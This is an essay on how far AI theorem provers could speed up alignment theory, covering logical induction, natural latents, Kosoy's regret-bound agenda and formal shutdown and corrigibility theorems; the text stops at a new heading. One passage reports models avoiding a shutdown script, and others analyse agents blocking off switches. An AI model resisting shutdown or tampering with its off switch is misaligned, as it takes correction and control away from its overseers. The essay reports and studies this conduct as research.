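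This is a good example of work that a prover could speed up but not finish. The chain of equalities and inequalities is routine to check once someone has written it in Lean. But whether a learning agent's error shrinks as required depends on the kind of learner assumed, and there is a separate literature on theorems about learners.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent that reasons with probabilities also needs them for mathematical claims it hasn't proved, including claims about its own code. Ordinary probability theory helps little, because it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, however hard the theorem is to prove. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016).

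"Logical Induction" describes a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true. On day *n* the market sets a price for each sentence φ, written ℙₙ(φ), which the agent uses as its probability that φ is true. Each day, a deductive process publishes more theorems.

Traders buy and sell at these prices. At any time, a trader's holdings have a possible value under each assignment of true and false that agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit over time.

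**The logical induction criterion.** A market satisfies the criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one condition, usually by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. For example, they show that the price of each sentence converges. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one. Each round would earn at least 20 cents and risk at most 40 cents. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so this can't happen in a market that meets the criterion.

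The full proof has to account for two constraints on the trader. Its orders must vary continuously with the price, so it can't suddenly start buying at exactly 40 cents and must buy gradually more as the price falls. It must also limit how many shares it holds, because if it kept buying and the price never recovered, its possible losses would be unbounded and it would no longer count as exploiting the market.

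According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), for any process that deduces theorems, there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion.

The question "does every market that meets the criterion have this property?" is exact enough to give to a prover, which would search for a trader that exploits any market without the property. But no theorem of this kind can guarantee good prices by a particular date. A market would still meet the criterion if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can earn only a finite amount in that time. Anyone who wants an AI system to have sensible beliefs by next year needs a stronger criterion, and would have to choose it before a prover could help.

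### When two agents can share a concept

Two agents can make the same predictions about the world and still describe it with different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives two conditions under which one agent can be sure of translating its variables into the other's. Suppose an agent observes X and Y and explains them using a latent variable Λ, meaning one it does not observe directly.

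- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X reveals nothing more about Y. In symbols, I(X; Y | Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: X alone reveals everything about Λ that X and Y reveal together, and so does Y alone. In symbols, I(Λ; Y | X) = 0 and I(Λ; X | Y) = 0.

I(U; V | W) measures, in bits, how much information U gives about V to someone who already knows W. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either of two well-separated parts of the gas gives the temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one part give no further information about those in the other, which satisfies mediation.

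Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so the theory has to account for the errors. The theory is simpler if the latent is deterministic, meaning a function of X and Y with no randomness of its own. Redundancy then means that X alone nearly determines the latent, and so does Y alone. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "nearly determines" as leaving almost no uncertainty, measured by the entropy H(Γ | X). Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

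Four months later Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen decided to study it for practice and to improve its error bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, as they explain in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it.

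In August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean after about a month of work with general AI models. It shows that there is a constant *C* such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values, some deterministic Γ satisfies

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ *C* · [I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent, and the bracket on the right is the total error of Λ. Lorell's proof gave *C* = 1771. He did not write it out in prose and joked that it was unfit for human company.

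Lean's check mattered a great deal here. Another researcher had spent about two weeks on the same problem with Anthropic's model Fable, which claimed a similar result. He asked Fable to formalize the proof but gave up after another week, because it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times and he couldn't tell how much of the argument was real. The statement of Lorell's proof was also unusually well tested, because someone else had already written the conjecture in Lean, independently and without AI. That person connected Lorell's proof to this version and ran the result through Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs.

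Other people then lowered the constant, mostly with AI, to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7, with Lean proofs. A computer calculation outside Lean indicates that *C* must be greater than 2. Lorell hopes that a proof with a constant close to the best possible one will show why the theorem holds. A proof of a very loose bound can rely on crude estimates that explain little.

AI also disproved a stronger version that one participant would have preferred, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error must be no larger than Λ's and its redundancy error at most a constant multiple of Λ's. In Claude Opus 5's counterexample, X is a fair coin flip, and Y is a copy of X that is wrong with probability *q*. Λ reveals X with a small probability *λ* and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is (1 − *λ*) · I(X; Y), slightly less than for a variable that is always blank. Its redundancy error is *λ*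 · *h*(*q*), where *h*(*q*) is the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y.

A deterministic latent can't reveal X only occasionally. If it is always blank, its mediation error is too large. If it isn't, its redundancy error is at least *h*(*q*), which is 1/*λ* times Λ's redundancy error. This ratio is 100 for *λ* = 0.01 and grows without bound as *λ* shrinks, so no constant works. The participant agreed and began to look for a weaker version that might be true. He also said that, despite all the computation he had spent on the problem, he didn't think it was especially important for the wider research programme.

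Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a related problem. They call a variable a redund if it satisfies the redundancy condition, and they conjecture that there is always a largest redund, which contains all the information about X and Y that any other redund contains. If redundancy holds exactly, the proof is easy. It uses a graph with a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between two dots if those values can occur together. A redund must take the same value at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout each connected group of dots. The variable that names the group therefore contains everything that any redund could. If redundancy holds only approximately, this argument fails because a combination of values that almost never occurs still joins two groups into one.

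One commenter sketched a counterexample to the approximate conjecture but warned that it might have holes. A prover could work on the question, but someone would first have to state it more precisely. Wentworth and Lorell ask for "reasonable" error bounds, suggest that small multiples such as 2 or 3 would do, and leave it to themselves to judge what is reasonable. A formal version would have to either specify a constant or make the weaker claim that some constant works.

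## Learning-theoretic alignment as a source of theorems to prove

Whether an agent can trust its own later choices depends partly on how fast its errors shrink as it learns. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic alignment programme studies such questions and has a long public list of open problems.

### Why the guarantees are about learning

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its world, gives more weight to simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and it is optimal only on average over all the worlds it considers, whereas people need an AI system that works in the world they live in.

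Kosoy therefore looks for guarantees that hold in every world in some class. She defines an agent as having learned a fact once it behaves as well as an agent could if it knew the fact. A theorem about learning can then establish which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs. Designers who want an AI system to learn human values, for example, have to know whether it will see enough evidence in a practical amount of time.

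She compares such proofs to those in cryptography, which reduce the question of security to one about assumptions. A provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Likewise, people would still have to check that the assumptions of an alignment theorem hold in the actual system.

### Regret

Most of these guarantees limit an agent's regret, the gap between the best policy's expected reward and the agent's. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after any history. If *V*(π, *e*, *T*) is the expected total reward of policy π in world *e* over *T* steps, then

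Regret(π, *e*, *T*) = max over σ of *V*(σ, *e*, *T*) − *V*(π, *e*, *T*).

The best policy σ can depend on *e*, so regret measures how much worse the agent does than one that knew its world from the start. A regret bound is an upper limit on regret that holds in every world of the class.

A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per step falls towards zero. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a bound of √*T*, the agent loses at most 100 over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. Over a million steps it loses at most 1,000, or 0.001 per step. With a bound of *T*/2, the agent could lose 0.5 per step forever, so the bound would not show that it learns.

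### Traps and passwords

Some classes of worlds have no sublinear bound. Suppose the agent's first action is either A or B. In world 1, A leads to reward 0 forever and B leads to reward 1 forever. In world 2, the rewards are swapped.

Any policy starts with A with some probability *p*. The best policy earns *T* in either world. The agent earns (1 − *p*)*T* in world 1 and *pT* in world 2, so its regret is *pT* in world 1 and (1 − *p*)*T* in world 2. These add up to *T*, so at least one is *T*/2 or more. The agent learns which world it is in from its first reward, but by then it can't change how much it will earn.

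Averaging reward over the two worlds hides the problem, because if they are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of *T*/2 and is therefore optimal by that standard.

The usual way to restore a bound is to assume that the world has no traps, meaning that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Real life has many traps, and Kosoy's example is jumping off a cliff. A weaker assumption is that the agent starts out knowing some safe actions and can use them to discover more. If the earlier example had a third action that was harmless, earned nothing and revealed which world the agent was in, the agent could take it once and have a regret of 1. In general, the guarantee would compare the agent only with policies that stick to the safe actions it can discover. Kosoy notes that when the agent considers a rich set of possible worlds, it can identify new safe actions only approximately.

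Even without traps, learning can take too long. For example, a terminal might give a reward only after the agent types the correct 40-bit password, and start again after each wrong attempt. The agent can always return to the start, and if it knew the password, it would never be much more than 40 steps from the reward. The world also has a short description, just the rules and the password's 40 bits. But an agent that doesn't know the password needs about 550 billion attempts on average. A good regret bound therefore can't depend only on the length of a world's description and the time needed to get around in it.

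### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Both examples assume that the true world is one of those the agent considers, which learning theorists call realizability. This assumption is implausible for an agent in the physical world, because the world contains the agent and other agents that may be just as complex. For example, if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation ever finishes.

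The commenter Vinayak Pathak questions how often this prevents learning. He accepts that a learner can't simulate a process more complex than itself, but he doubts that learning always requires an exact simulation. This is a fair point, since a person can learn how often a coin lands heads without modelling its flight. The hard part is proving that an agent with only this partial knowledge will act well.

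One approach adds a penalty to the regret bound for the distance between the true world and the nearest hypothesis. The penalty applies at every step, so it grows in proportion to *T*. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), this approach usually requires a hypothesis that is nearly right in every situation, but realistic approximations often fail in some situations.

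Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as an alternative. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, and it leaves open which of them applies. As Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the idea comes from imprecise probability theory, which decision theorists and economists had mostly been the ones to use. If Ψ is the set and *U* is the utility of the outcome, the agent chooses the policy π that achieves

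max over π of [ min over μ in Ψ of 𝔼(*U* | π, μ) ].

It computes each policy's expected utility under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest value.

Suppose a self-driving car at a junction can go or wait. Going earns 1 if the other driver yields and 0 otherwise, and waiting always earns 0.5. The car's hypothesis is that drivers yield with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, and that this probability may change each time for reasons the car can't model. In the worst case going earns 0.2 on average, so the car waits. A Bayesian car that spread its belief evenly over the range would expect 0.55 from going, so it would go.

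This looks too cautious, but the car can learn. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. For a hypothesis *M*, let *g*(*M*) be the highest worst-case expected reward that any action has in one round. Then

Regret(π, *M*, *T*) = max over worlds θ consistent with *M* of [ *T* · *g*(*M*) − 𝔼(total reward of π in θ) ].

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If drivers always yield with probability at least 0.8, and the car's list includes that hypothesis, then *g*(*M*) = 0.8. A sublinear bound means that the car's average reward must eventually come close to 0.8 or exceed it, even if the drivers' behaviour keeps changing within the allowed range. The car never needs an exact model of a driver. But the guarantee is only as strong as the true hypotheses on the list. If the only true one is "anything can happen", going guarantees nothing and the car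 can wait for ever without regret.

### What Appel and Kosoy proved

The 2025 paper, which Kosoy announced as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", examines which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn in this sense. A good action should either earn a high reward or help rule out hypotheses. The hard cases are hypotheses whose predictions nearly match those of the agent's current beliefs, but under which a different action would earn a higher reward.

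The paper measures this difficulty with a number *d*(ε), a version of the decision-estimation coefficient that other researchers had defined for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, *d*(ε) is the regret that the agent may have to accept in one round against hypotheses that it can't tell from its own beliefs to within a distance ε. The upper bound is

Regret ≤ 2*T* · *d*(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, where ε = √(β/*T*).

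Here β limits the total inaccuracy of the agent's predictions, α limits how much they overestimate its rewards, and δ is the chance that either limit fails. If *d*(ε) = ε, the first term is 2*T* · √(β/*T*) = 2√(β*T*), which is sublinear.

The predictions come from a market like the one in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's set. The market sets its predictions to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever and the errors must stop accumulating. For a finite list of *n* hypotheses, β is ln(2*n*/δ). With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is about 12.2, however many rounds the agent plays.

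The market also needs a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose the hypothesis that an action earns at least 0.7 is true, and the action earns 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is still too high. The pessimist profits from such predictions, which limits α to roughly √*T*.

Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat. The two bounds don't meet, as this comparison shows (it leaves out the cost of estimation):

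| How *d*(ε) shrinks | Upper bound grows like | Lower bound grows like |
|---|---|---|
| ε | *T*^(1/2) | Theorem doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | *T*^(3/4) | *T*^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | *T*^(5/6) | *T*^(3/4) |

The bounds are still close enough to determine which classes an agent can learn with regret that grows like *T* raised to some power below 1. If *d*(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such regret. The paper's algorithm achieves it if *d*(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can keep its prediction errors sublinear.

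One application is to worlds with finitely many states, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set. The best earlier bound grew like *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of episodes, and the new one grows like √*T*. Over a million episodes, those factors are 10,000 and 1,000, though the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so the theorem shows how little data an agent needs but doesn't give a practical way to use it.

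### Predicting with sets

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem that has no rewards and no probabilities. In each round the learner sees a situation *x* and names a set α of labels that might come next. The true hypothesis *h* gives the set *h*(*x*) of labels that are really possible, and then one of those labels, *y*, appears. The learner is right if

*y* ∈ α ⊆ *h*(*x*).

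The set α must contain what happened and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, when the learner predicts the next character of a Python file, only "=" can follow "2=" at the start of the file, but many characters can follow "2==". The learner is overconfident if α leaves out the character that appears, and underconfident if α includes an impossible one.

Kosoy proved that for every class of hypotheses, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over *N* rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly like √*N*, or grows in proportion to *N*. In ordinary online learning, where each situation has one correct label, the √*N* case doesn't occur.

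Ambiguity can make learning much slower. Suppose there are *n* situations, and both 0 and 1 are possible in all of them except one secret situation, where only 1 is possible. Seeing a 0 rules out only the current situation as the secret one, and seeing a 1 rules out nothing. The learner can be forced to make *n* − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 for *n* = 1,024. If each hypothesis allows only one label per situation, a learner with 1,024 candidates never has to make more than 10 mistakes, because it can predict the label that most remaining candidates give and discard at least half of them after each mistake.

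The paper assumes that the true set-valued hypothesis is on the learner's list. This assumption is easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, since a hypothesis can allow many outcomes, but the paper doesn't cover the case where the assumption fails.

### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It handles small decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

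Updating on an observation is technically difficult. If the agent discards the possibilities that didn't happen, its worst case can shift, and it may abandon a plan that was best in advance. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore carry forward the value of those possibilities. Suppose one distribution gave tails a probability of 0.7 and an expected reward of 1, and the coin lands heads. The agent multiplies future rewards under that distribution by 0.3 and adds a fixed 0.7. The distributions then compare as they did before the coin landed.

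Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than conventional learning agents in an environment with this kind of uncertainty. An agent designed around the worst case ought to do well there, so the result mainly shows that the mathematics can run on a computer.

They also tested Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000. The agent takes only the closed box, which is the better policy when the predictor is accurate. Kosoy considers this a case of non-realizability, because an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent.

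### Open problems, from exact to vague

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists many research directions, and Kosoy calls various ones "shovel-ready". They differ a lot in how much someone would have to decide before writing them in Lean. Most examples below are from her 2023 list, so work on some may have progressed since.

| Problem | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| Does a known result about learning the predictable part of an uncomputable sequence extend to parts that are random but follow a computable rule? | A proof |
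| How hard is it to compute the best average policy in worlds with traps? It is known to be at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, but may be harder | A proof |
| Do slightly imperfect players end up cooperating in long repeated games? | A choice between versions, then a proof |
| Is there a fast algorithm with √*T* regret for the finite worlds that Appel and Kosoy studied? | The algorithm, or a proof that none exists |
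| What is the true growth rate between Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds? | The rate |
| How fast can an agent learn which features of its history matter? | An assumption that excludes passwords, and the rate |
| Which assumptions about the world favour simple explanations, cover real life and still allow fast learning? | A definition |
| How can an agent have goals about things it doesn't observe? | An agreed definition |

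The problem about imperfect players shows how a conjecture can be nearly ready for a prover. In a logit equilibrium, each player chooses better strategies more often but sometimes chooses slightly worse ones. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used for FairBot, repeated 100 times. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat scores −1 and always defecting scores 0. These scores are close, so players will use both strategies. Against an even mixture of the two, tit-for-tat averages (−1 + 200)/2 = 99.5 and always defecting averages (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, so players abandon always defecting.

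Kosoy conjectures that something similar happens in every repeated game if the strategies are finite machines with enough states. She leaves open whether the number of states needs a fixed limit and whether the claim extends to games whose state changes at random. A prover could work on each version separately.

The problem about features of an agent's history shows how a bound can look more definite than it is. Kosoy originally asked for a regret bound that depends on the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the time needed to move between states. She later noted that the password problem arises even with few states. A world needs only about 80 states to track a 40-bit password, because it only has to record how many bits the agent has typed and whether any were wrong. One published solution assumes that an agent acting at random will probably reach every state, an assumption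 Kosoy considers too restrictive. She would rather treat the password as pure chance and count only the structured information in a world, but that bound is still a proposal.

Goals about the physical world are harder to state. AIXI's utility depends on what it observes, but a person may care about how many people have malaria, including people they will never hear of. The agent could maximize the expected value of that number given its observations, but Kosoy objects that this averages over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about the average needn't hold in the actual one. Agents with different senses would also have no common terms for comparing their goals.

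She has proposed formal models of hidden rewards and a method called Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI system would identify its user as a computation that the universe is running and learn that user's values. In an interview with Will Petillo, she calls the approach semi-formal. A prover could derive consequences from one of her definitions, but people would have to judge whether the definition captures what they mean by values.

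### Learning theory in Lean

A prover also needs a library that defines the objects in these problems. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions existing Lean projects on statistical learning theory, which studies how well conclusions from data generalize, and on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

Kosoy's problem of predicting with sets needs little preparation. Its success condition fits in two lines of Lean:

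```lean
def Correct {X Y : Type} (h : X → Set Y) (x : X) (α : Set Y) (y : Y) : Prop :=
  y ∈ α ∧ α ⊆ h x
```

The other main definitions involve finite sequences, finite sets of labels and trees. Appel and Kosoy's theorem needs much more, including closed convex sets of distributions, a distance between such sets, and an adversary that reacts to everything the agent has done. Someone would have to find compatible definitions of these or write them.

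AI systems can now do a lot of this work. LeanMarathon, a system of cooperating agents, formalized seven theorems from two recent papers and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. A separate reviewing agent compares each target statement with the original before the others start the proofs. Both papers were about Erdős problems, though, and Zhang and colleagues say the approach depends on a sufficiently complete Lean library.

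### Whether the theorems apply to real systems

Most current AI systems use deep learning, but Kosoy's theorems are about idealized learners. She acknowledges in the interview that nobody has a mathematical description of the regularities that neural networks exploit in real data. A regret bound for a market of bettors therefore establishes nothing about a language model. Petillo asked her why researchers shouldn't simply collect data on existing systems and build theories from the patterns.

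Kosoy replied that trends can break. A system's behaviour may change abruptly at some scale, or developers may switch to a different algorithm, and without a theory nobody would know where to expect the break. She compared this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide causes warming, so forecasts don't rest on a correlation alone. She wants experiments too, but argues that algorithms are mathematical objects that researchers can study before anyone builds a dangerous one.

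She sees three ways the theory could be useful. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning that connects to hers, use her theory to design new algorithms that replace deep learning, or build practical systems by analogy with algorithms they understand. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions, grew out of a simpler method with a solid theory in much the same way as this third option.

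Kosoy's reply is a good argument for having some theory, but it doesn't show that this theory will fit the systems people build. A proof about one system doesn't hold for another just because the two are analogous. A replacement for deep learning would have to compete with it, and the algorithm behind the 2025 bounds is too slow even for finite tables of states. A theory of deep learning would answer the objection most directly. She gives that work lower priority, partly because many academics already pursue it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable.

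Time is also a problem. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected AI capable of threatening humanity to be several decades away, and in 2023 she wrote that most of the programme's work still lay ahead. Her undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a team of two, herself and Appel, who wanted to hire a third researcher. Kosoy hopes AI will speed up proofs, but this would help such a small team most with the problems it has already defined, which don't include a theory of deep learning.

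## How much of alignment theory a prover could take over

Kosoy's programme needs definitions as well as proofs, and a prover supplies only the proofs. How much it would speed up her work, or other work in alignment theory, depends on how much of their time researchers spend on proofs.

### The research loop

Theoretical research tends to go round a loop:

1. Notice something that needs explaining.
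2. Choose definitions for it.
3. Conjecture something about whatever meets the definitions.
4. Prove the conjecture or refute it.
5. Compare the result with what you meant, and return to step 2 if they differ.

A proof-only system works on step 4, though its counterexamples can also show that the definitions from step 2 need changing.

Research on whether AI systems would resist shutdown has gone through every step. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

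People define the shutdown problem differently. Elliott Thornley, who studies it formally, wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. An agent could therefore meet Thorstad's definition but not Thornley's.

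Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence the button. Suppose an agent values its prospects at 4 if someone presses the button and at 10 if nobody does. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it blocks the button, and 90% if it tries to press the button itself. The expected values are

- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7
- block it: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4
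- press it: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

so the agent blocks the button. According to the theorem, every agent that prefers its prospects without a press will do the same, given six assumptions. Five are familiar from decision theory, such as transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what happens and not about whether it tampered with the button. If the agent above counts tampering as a loss of 3, blocking is worth only 6.4, and it leaves the button alone.

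A prover could confirm the theorem, but not whether real AI systems satisfy the sixth assumption. It also couldn't have explained the experiment. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind retested three leading models, telling them how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. All the resistance disappeared, so the original behaviour may have come partly from unclear instructions.

### How much time proofs take

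Suppose proving takes a share *p* of a project's time, and a prover makes that part *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

which approaches 1/(1 − *p*) as proofs become instant. The limit is 1.25 for *p* = 0.2, 2 for *p* = 0.5 and 10 for *p* = 0.9. If the "week or a month" that Yudkowsky's Bob expected to gain means one month in ten years, *p* is 1/120 and the speed-up is less than 1%.

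Other fields have a much larger *p*. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, describe using AI tools to write a 50-page paper on machine-learning theory in three weeks, work that would normally have taken months. If "months" means 13 weeks, the speed-up was about 4.3, so the AI must have taken over at least 1 − 3/13, or 77%, of the usual work.

That share includes drafting definitions and writing up as well as proving. The paper also suited the tools, because the two researchers already had the outlines of the proofs in mind. It concerns a network of learners that share a dataset but each see only some of its features, a set-up they could describe in a sentence because its parts have standard mathematical meanings. The AI also proved a lemma they hadn't known about, which simplified their main argument, and they say the AI contributed crucial ideas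 to later papers.

An Amazon Science essay estimates that the AI's proofs are right about three-quarters of the time. If errors are independent, an argument that needs ten lemmas proved this way has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of being right throughout, so each step needs checking. Lean could do this for proofs written in its language.

In March 2026, someone asked on LessWrong how researchers were using AI for agent foundations (*What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*). One answer came from a colleague of David Lorell, who later proved the natural latents conjecture in Lean. The two gave problems to language models about once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally they completed a technical proof by combining a few such facts, but for anything novel they were "almost always useless".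 According to a later reply, Claude Code sped up coding dramatically. When asked about the newer models Fable and Sol, the same person said they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but had not yet decided how useful they were for new theory.

Models were doing better on problems that mathematicians had already stated. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that models had solved over half of the research problems in a test called First Proof, with varying degrees of autonomy. Lorell's own proof, in August, also settled a conjecture that had already been stated, so it provides evidence about step 4 but little about step 2.

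### Proofs that nobody would have attempted

Like Bob's estimate, the formula leaves out proofs that researchers would attempt only if they were cheap.

Thornley's theorem has six assumptions. Each could be kept, replaced with one of two weaker versions, or dropped, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 versions of the theorem. Checking them all by hand, at one day per version, would take more than sixteen working years. Nobody would do this, so the work doesn't count towards *p*. A prover might get through most of the list in a week, and the results would show which assumptions the theorem needs.

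Researchers could use a prover to test definitions. They would list a few cases that a good definition of, say, goal stability must include and a few that it must exclude, then have the prover check thousands of candidate definitions against them. People would still have to choose the cases and judge the definitions that pass. Judging 50 of them at a day each would take ten working weeks.

Every list of tests for a definition should include whether anything meets it. If no agent does, then every claim that begins "all agents of this kind" is true, and a prover will confirm whichever of these claims the researcher hopes to prove.

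### A corrigibility theorem and its assumptions

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, shows why such tests matter. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi models this as a one-round game in which an assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself off. The assistant maximizes

α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅,

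where the weights are positive and get smaller from left to right.

| Term | What it rewards | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *U*₁ | Waiting for approval | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting off |
| *U*₂ | Keeping the off switch available | −1 to 0 |
| *U*₃ | Sending only true messages | 1 or −1 |
| *U*₄ | Avoiding large or irreversible effects | −1 to 0 |
| *U*₅ | Doing the task well | −*B* to *B* |

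The theorem says that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, avoids irreversible effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. It requires the weights to be far enough apart. Waiting gains 2α₁ over acting. At worst, it could lose 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on impact and 2*B*α₅ on the task, so the theorem assumes

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅.

With *B* = 1, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy this condition, because waiting gains 20 and can lose at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19. Two similar conditions protect truthfulness and low impact.

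The proof is easy because the utility directly rewards waiting. Building a system that has this utility is harder. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can do harm on average, for instance when people approve bad actions. To rule this out, he assumes that the person switches the assistant off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and that stopping is harmless on average.

He then extends the result to many rounds, allowing for small errors in what the assistant has learned. This version covers far fewer agents than it seems to. Let γ be the weight the assistant gives to the next round relative to the current one. One of the theorem's conditions is

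*c*α₄ − 2*B*α₅ > (2γ/(1 − γ)) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅), with *c* at most 1.

The left side is less than α₄. On the right, α₁, α₂ and α₃ are each larger than α₄, so the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. This means the theorem applies only to assistants that give the next round less than a ninth of the weight they give the current one, whereas designers of learning agents often set γ around 0.99.

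The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds has a similar problem. It requires the task utility in every safe situation to average at least *B*, but *B* is the highest value it can have, so the average must equal *B*. The permitted error is a multiple of the difference between that average and *B*, which is zero. The guarantee therefore holds only for an assistant that does the task perfectly and has learned without any error.

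Neither problem affects the one-round theorem or makes the longer theorem false, so a prover asked only to confirm the longer theorem could do so without revealing either problem. But if someone asked for an example with γ = 0.5, the prover could show in a few lines that none exists, and the author could look for better conditions.

### Eight questions about alignment

| Question | Formal version | What it leaves out | What a prover could settle |
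|---|---|---|---|
| Will an agent interfere with its off switch? | Thornley's theorem | Agents that object to tampering as such | Which of the six assumptions it needs |
| Will it accept correction? | Nayebi's five utilities | How to give a real system these utilities | Whether any agent meets the conditions |
| Will its goals survive when it changes itself? | Tiling agents | How well real learners predict their own choices | Whether a given kind of learner's errors shrink fast enough |
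| Will it deceive people? | Partly: Nayebi's *U*₃ | Silence, misleading truths and intent | Whether a policy in a small model ever sends a false message |
| Will it learn what people value? | Regret bounds and models of hidden rewards | What counts as a person's values | How fast a given class of agents can learn |
| Will it seek power? | Theorems about reward maximizers in simple worlds | Which goals training produces | How many of the possible goals favour staying on in a given world |
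| Will its concepts match ours? | Natural latents | Whether human concepts are natural latents | The best constant in the error bound |
| Is it an agent at all? | No agreed one | What the word should cover | Whether two proposed definitions agree |

Most of these questions have a formal version, so the complaint that alignment theory has nothing to give a prover is too strong. But an answer about the formal version may not apply to the original question. For example, an assistant that says nothing gets the maximum score under *U*₃.

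Thorstad finds a gap of this kind in the usual argument about power, which is that most agents will resist shutdown because staying on helps with a wide range of goals. An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and together they may favour shutting down. A prover could work out the consequences of any mix of goals, but someone has to say which mixes are realistic.

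Small changes to a model can also reverse its conclusion. Nayebi cites a version of the off-switch game in which neither the person nor the assistant has full information. In that version, giving the person more information can make the assistant less likely to wait for approval.

### Definitions that Lean accepts

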